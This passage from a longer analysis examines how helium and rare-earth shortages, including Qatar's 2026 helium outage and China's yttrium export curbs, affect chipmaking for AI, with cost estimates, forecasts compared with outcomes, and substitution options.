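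The usual figure for a whole fab, 500,000 cubic metres a year at an advanced TSMC site, has a similar problem. In an online exchange between two pseudonymous users, whitequark and be_far, be_far passes the number on but says that everyone repeats it and no source ever turned up.

The two figures are consistent, but one may have been derived from the other. If the TSMC fab processes 100,000 wafers a month, it would use about 0.42 cubic metres of helium per wafer. In October 2026, 财联社 reported market prices of $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, or about $21 to $42 per cubic metre, so the helium for one wafer would cost $9 to $18.

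National statistics allow a rougher check of the 500,000 cubic metres a year assumed for a TSMC fab. Chipmaking used 9% of American helium in 2016, according to USGS figures that the Semiconductor Industry Association cites. If the share is still the same, American fabs use about 4.6 million cubic metres a year, roughly nine times the assumed figure. The United States has many more than nine fabs, but most are smaller or less advanced, so 500,000 cubic metres is plausible for a very large one.

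### What a higher price does

The $10 figure is doubtful, so the table also shows the result at five times that amount. The percentages are the extra cost as a share of the wafer's $15,000 value.

| Price of helium | Wafer that takes $10 of helium | Wafer that takes $50 of helium |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $10 | $50 |
| Three times as high | $30 (0.13% extra) | $150 (0.67% extra) |
| Ten times as high | $100 (0.6% extra) | $500 (3% extra) |

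A fab could pay any of these prices and stay in business, although the percentages would be higher for cheaper wafers. Even a tenfold rise in the price of helium would matter less to an AI chipmaker than a small drop in the share of its chips that work.

Running out of helium would cost a fab far more than the helium itself. In 2013 testimony to the US Senate, reproduced by the Semiconductor Industry Association, Carolyn Duran of Intel said that a disruption of even a few days could slow a fab and a long one could shut it down. A fab therefore has good reason to pay for equipment that saves helium, even when the helium saved is worth little.

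### Where most of the helium probably goes

Wafer cooling may account for only a small part of a fab's helium consumption, although it gets the most attention. The helium behind a wafer mostly stays in place, so the machine only has to replace what leaks out. A flow of 2 to 4 cubic centimetres a minute can be enough for small research etchers.

At a much more generous 50 cubic centimetres a minute, a fab with 1,000 etching chambers running all year without a break would use about 26,000 cubic metres of helium in them, or 5% of the 500,000 that an advanced fab supposedly uses. Helium used as a carrier or flushing gas can flow at litres per minute, so those uses could easily account for much of the rest.

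If this calculation is right, the use that is hardest to replace needs little helium, and a fab that is short of helium could protect that use by saving elsewhere. But the calculation relies on a total that can't be traced to a source and a made-up number of chambers. A fab would need to meter its own machines to check the result.

### Which uses can a fab cut quickly?

The times below are rough estimates based on the work that each change involves. They are not industry figures.

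| Use | Way to save | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing idle machines | Reduce the flow or turn it off | Days to weeks |
| Leak detection | Spray less, or use a hydrogen mixture | Weeks, if the detector allows it |
| Flushing between steps | Switch to nitrogen or argon | Weeks to months |
| Cooling in load locks | Switch to nitrogen or argon | Weeks to months |
| Carrying chemicals in deposition | Switch gas and retune the process | Months |
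| Cooling during etching | Reduce leaks, then retune for another gas | Months, longer with a new chuck |
| Any use with suitable exhaust | Install recovery equipment | About a year or more |

Fabs have already made some of the easy savings. The Semiconductor Industry Association says its members cut their helium use and recycled the gas after earlier shortages, and that further opportunities are "extremely limited". But Lam Research, which makes etching machines, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Less Helium In Semiconductor Manufacturing* that it has already saved its customers a significant amount of helium per wafer and that more savings are possible. Lam gives no figures and has an interest in selling more efficient machines. Both could be right if the remaining savings need new equipment.

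Fabs can't always lower the flow either. If a fab reduces the helium pressure behind a wafer, less heat escapes, so the wafer warms up. A better seal at the wafer's edge avoids this problem because it reduces the leak while keeping the pressure up.

### What it takes to switch gases

Before a fab can cool wafers with argon instead of helium during etching, engineers have to check that the gas controllers can handle argon, since a controller calibrated for helium would misread the flow. They then run test wafers fitted with temperature sensors. If the wafers get too hot, engineers can raise the gas pressure, which requires a stronger grip on the wafer. They can also chill the chuck that holds the wafer, or lower the plasma power, which slows the machine.

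Next, they etch real wafers and compare the patterns with those made using helium. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, so it takes that long to learn how many of its chips work. The fab has to repeat much of this for every process and type of machine, and some customers will want to approve the change. There are hundreds of steps, so a fab would sensibly start with those that use the most helium and best tolerate temperature changes.

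### Recovering helium from exhaust

A recovery system collects exhaust from the machines, removes toxic and reactive chemicals, and separates the helium from the remaining gases. It can separate them with membranes that let helium through faster, or with materials that trap the other gases under pressure. Then it purifies the helium, tests it and sends it back to the machines.

Helium is hard to recover mainly because some of it is very dilute. Suppose 10 cubic centimetres of helium a minute leaks from behind a wafer and mixes with the 25 litres of nitrogen a minute that protects the vacuum pump. The exhaust then contains 0.04% helium, about as little as Qatar's natural gas. A machine that uses a lot of helium as a carrier gas produces much richer exhaust. The patent application *Helium Recovery From Semiconductor Cluster Tools* (Lose, 2009) proposes measuring the helium in the waste gas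 and recovering it only when there is enough to be worthwhile.

The high recovery rates that suppliers quote cover only the gas that reaches the recovery unit. Air Liquide's *Helium Recovery & Purification Systems* lists rates of up to 98%. If a fab collected the exhaust from half of its helium use and recovered 90% of that helium, it would save 45% of its total. At the same recovery rate, it could make up for a 20% cut in deliveries by collecting the exhaust from only about 22% of its use. The Air Liquide document also says that a plant typically delivers its first gas less than a year after the customer decides to buy it, but these plants process raw helium from gas producers, and a working fab would also need new pipes from many machines.

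Experience with other gases suggests that recovery inside a fab is feasible but slow to develop. The hydrogen system that Bailey describes took ten years to develop and recovers 70% to 80% of the hydrogen from EUV machines. It splits hydrogen into protons and electrons, so it could not recover helium. Cymer has built a neon recycling system for its lasers, according to Roman and colleagues.

Sources conflict on whether chipmakers already recycle helium. Lam's undated article says nobody actively recycles it yet, but the Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2023 that chipmakers recycle it as far as they can. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese companies are developing systems that reprocess up to 98% of the helium.

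Recycling also has risks. It makes a fab less dependent on deliveries, but Semiconductor Digest's *Recovery and recycling of process gases* points out that a breakdown of the recycling system can also interrupt the supply. Contamination may spread further than it would from a single bad container. A cautious fab would keep some delivered helium in reserve and build the recycling system before a shortage starts.

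Using less helium per wafer may not reduce total demand for long. The market research company IDTechEx predicts in Silicon Semiconductor that chipmakers' helium demand will grow more than fivefold by 2035. If that growth takes ten years, it averages about 17% a year, and halving the helium used per wafer would offset a little over four years of growth.

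## What happened to chipmaking when Qatar's helium was cut off in 2026?

Chipmakers kept producing chips after Qatar's helium plants stopped on 2 March 2026. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reported at the end of July that fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

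The outage cut the world's helium supply by about a third while demand for AI chips was rising fast, so it is the closest thing to a real test of whether a helium shortage slows AI. The test is imperfect, mainly because chipmakers and gas companies were using up stored helium for part of the year.

### From the first strikes to a partial restart

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February. Iran then attacked Ras Laffan, the industrial complex where Qatar liquefies its natural gas and separates out the helium. Tom's Hardware dates the first strikes to 28 February and the declaration of force majeure to 2 March, while Chan dates the declaration to 4 March. Both say production stopped on 2 March.

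Missiles hit the complex on 18 March, and Chan reports more strikes the next day. The plants had already been idle for two weeks, but the strikes made part of the loss last much longer. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*, an analysis of what the outage meant for Chinese chipmakers, wrongly says that the strikes took all production offline. The Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* estimates that the damage removed 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity and about 310 million cubic feet (8.8 million cubic metres) of helium a year, which is 14% of the country's helium exports.

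Undamaged plants had nowhere to send their helium, because the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Gulf by sea, was effectively closed from the start of the war. Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*, a Reuters report from March, quotes Aleksandr Romanenko of the research firm IndexBox, who put the loss at about 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month. This is one-twelfth of Qatar's 2025 output, so it applies only to months when no helium got out.

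The closure also trapped about 200 helium containers in the Middle East, Phil Kornbluth told Chan. Each holds 27,000 cubic metres, so together they could carry 5.4 million cubic metres, roughly a month of Qatari output. Gas companies needed those containers to collect replacement helium elsewhere.

By June, the state gas company was ready to restart LNG production, according to Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*. But ships still had to get through the strait, and attacks on them continued into November.

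### How much helium was leaving Qatar by December?

Autumn reports on Qatar's exports seem to contradict each other. In late September, The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) said LNG shipments to Asian and European buyers would remain suspended into November and early December. Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026) reported similar disruption on 12 October. But eight days later, *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge* (Sergie, 2026) counted at least 20 cargoes through the Strait of Hormuz since early September. In November, Marketplace still described Qatar's helium as cut off.

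Most of these reports are compatible. Force majeure excuses QatarEnergy from its contracts, but the company can still ship gas whenever a tanker can get out. The number of cargoes that leave the port can also differ from the number that leave the Gulf. gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) gives 13 to 15 departures from Ras Laffan per ten days in early November, up from about 11 in October, but only 11 loaded tankers left the strait in the ten days to 8 November. Both counts are uncertain because most of the ships hide their positions.

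By late November, the figures for Qatar's LNG exports agreed well. Abdulhameed (2026), in *Qatar's LNG exports hit highest level since start of Middle East war*, cites the analytics firm Kpler's figure of about 1.4 cargoes a day, around half the pre-war rate. Rahman (2026), in *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, reports a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for the month. That is also about half of Ras Laffan's pre-war capacity of 77 million tonnes a year, or 6.4 million a month.

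None of these figures is for helium. Cailian Press (财联社) reported in October that helium production had partly resumed and shipping through the strait was still far below its pre-war level. If helium exports recovered at the same rate as LNG exports, Qatar was exporting about 2.6 million cubic metres of helium a month by the end of November.

The true figure could be lower, because helium travels on container ships, whose owners may be less willing to enter the Gulf, and because empty containers have to return to Qatar to be refilled. It could also be higher, because lorries can take helium containers to ports outside the strait. Marketplace's description of Qatar's helium as "cut off" was probably out of date by November, but supply was still far below normal.

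The mid-2029 repair date that made headlines in December applies to only part of the lost production (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). Varghese (2026), in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*, reports that energy minister Saad al-Kaabi said two damaged LNG trains, or production lines, should return between mid and late 2029. Before the war, these two trains made about 17% of Qatar's LNG.

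The other lines are held up by the lack of safe passage through the strait. Al-Kaabi said in September that Qatar could restore normal LNG capability within about two weeks of the strait reopening (The Peninsula, *Qatar LNG capabilities could return to normal within couple of weeks*, 2026). QFC estimates that the damaged lines account for 14% of Qatar's helium exports, so the other 86% could return years before 2029. The lasting loss would be less than 5% of world helium output.

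### The spring forecasts

In March, Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock* and Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* warned of trouble for fabs. The consultancy Oxford Economics was calmer in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026). So was G. Dan Hutcheson, a chip analyst at TechInsights, who in May called the shortage "still a nothing burger" in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (2026) and noted that he had predicted as much in March.

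| Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware: fabs are weeks away from feeling the loss | March | Prices rose at once, but Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip production by mid-May |
| Oman Observer: TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could struggle to keep lines running | March | No broad disruption by the end of July |
| Kornbluth: the worst of the shortage will probably come early, while companies reposition containers | March | Spot prices were higher in October than in March |
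| Kornbluth: chipmakers might get 95% of their needs | March | Unclear, though suppliers did ration at least one fab |
| Trivium China: smaller Chinese fabs could run out in weeks | Spring | Unclear |
| Oxford Economics: no immediate threat to chip production | 23 April | Correct until at least the end of July |

The calmer forecasts were more accurate, and for the right reasons. Oxford Economics expected chipmakers to find other helium sources, outbid other industries and draw on reserves, and they did all three. It also warned that a long war could threaten other materials, and that a shortage of any one of them could stop a production line. Bromine was one material at risk, because South Korea gets 90% of its imported bromine from Israel, according to the Tom's Hardware article on the two-week clock.

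Some of the warnings are hard to prove wrong because they were conditional. Aris wrote that fabs would have to shut down "if helium supplies dry up", which is probably true, but supplies never dried up. The world lost a third of its helium supply, and much of the alarm came from assuming that fabs would therefore lose nearly all of theirs.

Opinion was still divided in the summer. On the same day, DIGITIMES published Wang's report of no broad disruption and an interview titled *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026).

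### Did chip output fall?

Chipmakers' own assurances are the weakest evidence that the helium cutoff did not disrupt chipmaking. In early March, SK Hynix told Reuters there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it, according to Marketplace. But the company had customers and shareholders to reassure, and helium shipped from Qatar before the war was still arriving in Asia.

Hutcheson's finding is better evidence, because it concerns actual sales and production. But an advanced wafer spends about three months in a fab, so most of the advanced chips sold in his ten-week period came from wafers started before the outage. His finding about production is more informative, but it also covers only the start of the shortage. The last shipments from Qatar took about a month to reach Asia, so by mid-May the fabs there had gone without new Qatari helium for only about six weeks.

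Stocks could have postponed any effect much longer. Firstpost (2026) cites suppliers who said in March that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months of helium. If the two companies relied on Qatar for 65% of their helium, as South Korea does overall, and their other suppliers kept delivering, they would use up stocks at only 65% of the normal rate:

- Four months of stock would last 4 / 0.65, or about 6 months.
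- Six months of stock would last 6 / 0.65, or about 9 months.

If they found no new supplier, the companies would have run out between early October 2026 and early January 2027, counting from the end of March, when the last Qatari containers arrived. Production in July is therefore little evidence of how they would cope once their stocks were gone. The stocks may have been smaller if the suppliers' figure included helium not yet delivered. Hutcheson writes that both companies had reported limited inventory, but that this did not seem true ten weeks into the shortage.

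The evidence for the autumn is thinner. Hayes would probably have heard if a large fab had closed, but not if a fab had run some machines more slowly or delayed an expansion. Company revenue also would not show whether output had fallen, because a shortage of memory chips was raising prices at the same time. If a memory maker sold 5% fewer chips at prices 30% higher, its revenue would rise by about 24%.

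A loss of a few per cent could also have gone unnoticed in sales of AI accelerators, though a sudden loss of a third of output would have been hard to miss. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 26% a quarter. If helium shortages had removed 5% of the chips in one quarter, growth would still have been about 19%, and an outsider could easily have attributed the difference to a late product launch.

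The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries told investors to expect the added costs to lower its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of 2026, according to Hutcheson. That is consistent with the earlier estimates of helium use per wafer, which imply that a threefold price rise would cost between 0.13% and 0.67% of the wafer's value. A cost of this size is far too small to make a fab cut production.

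### What replaced the missing helium

The United States supplied much of the replacement. Its helium exports rose by 70% after the war began, according to Wyoming's energy authority, cited by 财联社. A 70% rise on 2025 exports of 38 million cubic metres would add 27 million a year, or about 2.2 million a month, which is a little over 40% of what Qatar had been producing. That would supply more than 50 advanced fabs if each used 500,000 cubic metres a year, though that figure is doubtful.

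American production had been flat for years and could not have jumped by 27 million cubic metres. Americans used only about 51 million cubic metres in 2025, so they are also unlikely to have given up more than half of it. Much of the extra helium probably came from storage, unless the 70% describes only a few unusually busy months. 财联社 reports that some suppliers were drawing on helium in underground caverns. These stocks helped in 2026, but suppliers would have less in reserve if another outage began before they refilled the caverns.

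Trade shifted quickly. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, reported in mid-July that the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to all three. This does not prove that they had replaced all the supply they lost, because a country can become the largest supplier simply when the previous one stops selling.

Most American helium comes from one plant in Wyoming, according to the state authority, so an accident there could now hurt Asian fabs that used to depend on Ras Laffan. The Chinese news outlet Cailian Press (财联社) also questions how long the United States can keep supplying so much.

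Higher prices helped move the helium. In March, Kornbluth told Reuters that spot prices had doubled, while Anish Kapadia of AKAP Energy put the rise at about 50%. Estimates can differ this much because the spot market is small. Kornbluth said it handles only about 2% of helium in normal times. By October the spot price had tripled, as CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026) reported.

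Even the top of October's price range, $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, was well below the record of more than $2,000 set in past shortages. Romanenko had expected an outage of 60 to 90 days to raise delivered prices by 25% to 50%. The tripled spot price does not show whether that forecast was right, because most chipmakers buy under contracts.

### How a one-third cut can spare chipmakers

In the Reuters report, Kornbluth expected suppliers to give MRI scanners and rocket launches all the helium they needed, give chipmakers perhaps 95% of what they needed, and make deeper cuts for welding, diving and balloons. Whether this rationing can work depends on how much helium the priority users need.

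Suppose supply falls by a share c of normal demand, and priority users normally take a share s. If they still get all they need, everyone else receives this fraction of their normal supply:

(1 − c − s) / (1 − s)

If supply is cut by a fraction c, priority users can still be fully supplied as long as their share of normal demand, s, is no more than 1 − c. After a cut of one-third, that limit is two-thirds.

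*Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) puts the chip industry's share of world helium demand at 10% to 15%. Trivium China puts it at 20% to 25%, and health care's share at 25% to 30%. The table combines these figures and ignores the market's surplus at the start of 2026, so it slightly overstates the shortage. The last row adds an invented figure of 15% for defence, rockets and research.

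| Priority users | Share of normal demand | What priority users get | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 10%, health care 25% | 35% | 100% | 49% |
| Chips 15%, health care 30% | 45% | 100% | 39% |
| Chips 25%, health care 30% | 55% | 100% | 26% |
| Chips 25%, health care 30%, others 15% | 70% | 95% | 0% |

Even with the higher estimates, chipmakers and hospitals could still get all their helium after a complete loss of Qatar's supply, but other users would be left with a quarter of their usual amount, and many of them would have to stop work. If the list of priority users grows to cover 70% of demand, nobody else gets any helium and the priority users are still 5% short. A fab could probably manage a shortage of that size, since it could turn down the flow to idle machines within weeks.

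The real allocation was less orderly than this because no single authority distributes the world's helium. Each gas company rations its own customers under its own contracts, and Trivium China points out that health care and the military may get priority over chipmakers. A fab can therefore run short even when the world has enough helium for every fab.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Polar Semiconductor

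Taiwan was more exposed to the cutoff than any other major buyer. It bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). This customs category includes helium and other noble gases. Of these gases, Qatar sells mostly helium, so its share of Taiwan's helium alone may have been even higher.

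Taiwan had to replace 88% of its helium supply, and its remaining suppliers alone would have to send about eight times as much as before to do it. South Korea had to replace 65%, which would take nearly three times as much from its remaining suppliers. But both countries could buy from the wider world market, which still had two-thirds of its helium, and chipmakers could afford to pay more than most competing buyers.

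Hutcheson says TSMC was also protected by diversified contracts, large stocks and equipment that recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 80% can make the same supply last five times as long. But Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation, quoted by Krugel, said that the large chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea tend to keep little helium in reserve. There had been no broad disruption by July, which fits Hutcheson's description better, although fresh deliveries from America could also explain it.

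According to Hutcheson, Intel and Micron were less exposed because they buy mostly American helium. Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, so part of the supply of that memory would have been fairly well protected even if South Korea had run short of helium.

The clearest case of rationing at a chipmaker is Polar Semiconductor, in Minnesota, whose helium allocation was restricted even though the United States produces its own helium and gets very little from Qatar. The shortage probably reached Polar through gas companies that had to spread the loss among customers or could earn more by exporting.

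A restriction at one of Polar's three suppliers need not be serious. If each supplied a third of the fab's helium, the fab would lose about 17% of its supply if one halved its deliveries, and less than 7% if one cut them by a fifth. Polar makes neither processors nor memory, so even a stoppage there would not have reduced AI companies' supply of either.

### China's imports and its export ban

China imports well over 85% of its helium, and Trivium China estimates that more than half of those imports came from Qatar. Russia supplied another 40% in 2025. China produces about 3 million cubic metres a year, so these shares imply that it uses at least 20 million and bought at least 8.5 million from Qatar.

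Russia could not easily fill that gap. By the same arithmetic, it was already selling China about 7 million cubic metres. It would have had to more than double that from a total output of 18 million. Its export controls were partly meant to meet military needs, and Krugel reports that Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy infrastructure had reduced supply further.

Chinese buyers felt the shortage within weeks. The price of the purest grade rose by 110% from the end of February, and most suppliers stopped quoting spot prices to serve customers with long-term contracts. China has no state helium reserve, and its fabs are not known for keeping large stocks or recovering much of their helium. Trivium China therefore thought small Chinese fabs could run out in weeks, while the leading chipmakers elsewhere in Asia might last six months.

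The Chinese fabs most at risk of running out of helium make older types of chip for sensors, chargers and electric cars. Trivium China expects suppliers to come under pressure to favour "national champion" chipmakers, a group that would surely include SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors. A shortage in China could close several small fabs with little effect on the country's AI chip production.

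On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) takes the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the risks in the Middle East to last, and warns that it could tighten the world market. The direct effect must have been small, because China produces little helium. The ban could matter more if Chinese traders had been reselling imported helium, such as Russian gas, to other Asian countries. Wang's July analysis does list the ban among the reasons Taiwan, South Korea and Japan turned to the United States.

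In October, Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) still named Chinese and Russian export curbs as causes of the shortage. Each government had a sensible reason to keep its helium at home, but such curbs make it harder for the gas to reach the users who would pay most for it. By late August, China was also trying harder to secure more supply, according to Li's *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (2026).

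### The neon scare of 2022

Chipmakers had faced a similar supply scare four years earlier. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of many deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Neon prices rose several-fold, but fabs kept running and world chip sales reached a record that year, though commentators had predicted shortages.

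The Tom's Hardware article on the two-week clock compares the two events and attributes shortages of both neon and helium in 2022 to the invasion. The invasion cannot fully explain the helium shortage, because an explosion had closed Russia's Amur plant a month earlier. South Korea responded to the 2022 shortages by looking for more suppliers and starting to produce such gases at home.

Stocks helped in both cases, but chipmakers otherwise adjusted differently. They are the main buyers of neon, so they could not take it from other users, as they could take helium from balloon sellers and welders. They used less neon and found new producers. Neon comes from air, and any country with large air-separation plants, which steelmakers often have, can add equipment to extract it. South Korea did so within months. It could not do the same for helium, because it has no suitable gas fields and air contains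 too little helium.

Neon's recovery is therefore weak evidence that chipmakers can withstand a long helium shortage. Chipmakers were also lucky that demand for phones and computers fell in the second half of 2022, which reduced the strain on fabs. In 2026, by contrast, demand for AI chips kept growing throughout the helium outage.

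## Where are rare earths used in chips, chipmaking machines and data centres?

Fabs use up rare earths in the liquids that polish wafers and in the coatings that protect etching machines. The magnets in motors, pumps and hard drives contain larger amounts, while lasers, optical fibre, capacitors and some chips contain traces.

No good figures exist for how much of any rare earth the chip industry uses. Government statistics use categories such as "polishing" and "magnets", which combine chipmaking with glassmaking and car manufacturing. The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

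| Element | Use in AI hardware | How long stocks or parts last | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | Polishing wafers | Weeks to months | Silica particles |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching machines | Months | Coatings with less yttrium |
| Neodymium, often with dysprosium or terbium | Magnets in motors, pumps and hard drives | About 5 years in a hard drive, often over 10 in a machine | Weaker magnets, or ones without dysprosium and terbium |
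| Ytterbium and neodymium | Lasers that cut and mark wafers | Years | Other lasers |
| Erbium | Amplifiers for long optical fibres | 10 years or more | Other types of amplifier |
| Dysprosium | Capacitors in servers | As long as the server | Other additives, many of them also rare earths |
| Scandium | Radio filters in phones, some fuel cells | As long as the device | Filters and fuel cells without scandium |

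### Cerium oxide for polishing wafers

A wafer's surface becomes uneven as a fab builds up layers on it, and lithography machines can't focus sharply on an uneven surface. So the fab polishes the wafer flat by pressing it against a rotating pad wetted with slurry, a liquid full of tiny abrasive particles. Cerium oxide particles bond chemically to silicon dioxide, the glass that insulates parts of a chip, and pull it away as they move. With the right additives, they remove this glass much faster than they remove silicon nitride, so a thin nitride layer can stop the polishing at the right depth.

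Some assumed figures give an idea of the scale. If each polishing step takes 200 grams of slurry containing 1% cerium oxide, ten steps would use 20 grams of the oxide per wafer, and a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month would need 24 tonnes a year. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) gives an average 2025 price of $1.71 per kilogram for ordinary cerium oxide, so the raw material would cost the fab about $41,000 a year. The finished slurry costs far more, because a single oversized particle can scratch a wafer.

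Cerium is usually one of the most plentiful rare earths in the ore, and mines operated for neodymium produce it regardless of demand. China also did not include cerium in its 2025 export controls on rare earths. A disruption at one of the few slurry makers, such as Resonac in Japan, is more likely to cause trouble than a cerium shortage.

Cerium oxide slurry keeps for about six months to a year before its particles start to clump, which limits how much a fab can store, though the dry oxide keeps indefinitely. Silica particles can replace cerium oxide in some steps, but they usually polish more slowly and do not stop as cleanly at the nitride layer, so a fab would need months of testing before switching.

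### Yttrium coatings in etching machines

The plasma that etches a wafer also attacks the walls of the chamber. Tiny flakes from worn parts can land on the wafer and ruin chips, so equipment makers coat some parts with yttrium oxide or a similar compound (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). Yttrium resists the fluorine in many plasmas well because the fluoride that forms on its surface does not evaporate. The coating still wears away slowly, so fabs send parts out for recoating or buy new ones.

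A chamber with one square metre of surface coated 0.2 mm thick would carry about 1 kilogram of yttrium oxide. If two-thirds of the powder misses the part during spraying, coating the chamber takes 3 kilograms. At November 2026 prices of about $1,150 per kilogram outside China, the powder would cost $3,450. That is little for a machine worth millions of dollars, so a coating firm can afford yttrium if it can find it.

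Fabs could also make coatings last longer by running the plasma more gently or accepting more defects. Richard Thurston, head of the chip company Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Jackson, Lampert and colleagues of Reuters in November 2025 that shortages would lengthen production times, raise costs and make equipment less efficient, but that immediate shutdowns were unlikely.

*Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026) describes substitutes for yttrium as generally much less effective and recycling as insignificant. Yttrium aluminium garnet is a partial substitute that needs about half as much yttrium for a coating of the same thickness. Aluminium oxide, which protected older machines, contains no yttrium but wears faster.

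### The yttrium shortage of 2025 and 2026

China began requiring export licences for yttrium in April 2025, and prices inside and outside the country diverged. The February 2026 figure below is the November price plus the 60% rise that Taipei Times (2026) reported.

| Date | Yttrium oxide in Europe ($ per kg) | Yttrium oxide in China ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| November 2025 | 270 | 7 |
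| February 2026 | about 430 | not reported |
| November 2026 | 1,150 | 9 |

Johnston estimates that mines produced ore containing 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide in 2025, and that China exported only about 1,600 tonnes. The world did not run out of yttrium, and a small increase in Chinese exports could end the shortage elsewhere.

Japan lost the most. China sent it 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025, by 王's figures. Japan's imports from all countries fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. These figures imply that Japan roughly tripled its purchases from other countries, but the increase replaced only about a fifth of what it lost from China. Supply did not improve during the year. TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026) gives 204 tonnes for the first half, which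 leaves about 90 for the third quarter.

Coating companies and their suppliers were the first to run short of yttrium. Taipei Times reports that two North American firms had paused coating production by February 2026, and one of them was turning away smaller and overseas customers to save material for larger ones. Another company in the supply chain ran out and stopped selling products that contain yttrium oxide. In Japan, Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to turn Chinese yttrium into coating materials and sell them to Chinese equipment makers. By August it had almost nothing to spare for export and was considering closing the sales office it had opened in China in April.

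No chipmaker or maker of chipmaking machines has reported losing output, although one industry source earlier told Jackson and colleagues that the shortage was a "9 out of 10" in severity. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, reported no major disruption among Japanese equipment makers in August 2026, and the glass and materials company AGC was still coating parts. In November the memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected, which is useful evidence because the flash memory it makes requires long etching through many layers.

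Profit forecasts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In October, Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) reported that Tokyo Electron, a major maker of etching machines, expected its operating profit to rise by 87%. A company that could not get coated parts would be unlikely to make such a forecast, though it could still be delivering some machines late. *Kioxia Holdings' April-Dec. Net Profit Projected to Surge 24-Fold* (2026) is even weaker evidence about output, because the high price of memory could raise profits even if Kioxia made fewer chips.

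Stocks may also have hidden the problem. In November 2025, six industry sources told Jackson and colleagues that they estimated stocks outside China at between one and twelve months' consumption. If a company then received 30% of its normal supply, roughly Japan's position in 2026, it would have to draw the other 70% from its stock. One month's stock would last about six weeks and twelve months' stock about 17 months, until April 2027, so the companies with the largest stocks may not have run short yet.

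Japanese officials and traders warned in October of disruption to chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied that supplies were about to run out. Outsiders cannot easily check either view, because Japan keeps the size of its reserves secret.

### Why the price has not brought much new yttrium

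At nearly 200 times its old price, yttrium should attract producers. In November 2025 the American company ReElement planned to make 200 tonnes a year by December and 400 by March 2026. The higher figure would exceed the roughly 300 tonnes that the United States consumed in 2025. But Johnston wrote in February 2026 that the United States had no fully commercial plant that could separate or refine yttrium.

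Other plans will take longer. 王 reports that USA Rare Earth delivered the first yttrium oxide from its demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026, mainly for customers to test. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028. Solvay, which separates rare earths in France, expects its new supply of raw material from Brazil in 2028.

Investors also have reason to doubt that the price outside China will stay high. A new mine or separation plant has to earn money for ten years or more, and the price could collapse as soon as China exports more. USA Rare Earth signed a 15-year sales contract for its Brazilian project that guarantees minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, but not for yttrium. The supply of yttrium, like that of helium-4, depends on what producers can earn from the materials extracted with it.

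### Magnets in motors, pumps and hard drives

Neodymium magnets are mostly iron, with about 30% rare earths by weight and a little boron. They are the strongest permanent magnets on the market, so motors that use them can be small, light and fast. Heat can demagnetise them, so manufacturers replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which usually make up no more than several per cent of the magnet's weight.

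Magnetic motors in a lithography machine move the stage that holds the wafer. The stage has to start and stop very quickly and still place the wafer to within a few nanometres. Etching machines use vacuum pumps whose rotors spin tens of thousands of times a minute, with magnets in the motor and often in the bearings. The robots that carry wafers between machines also contain magnets. Sourceability's *Rare earth supply constraints tighten as new export controls pass* lists lithography machines among the users of dysprosium magnets, but equipment makers do not publish the amounts. A water-cooled stage may need little or no dysprosium.

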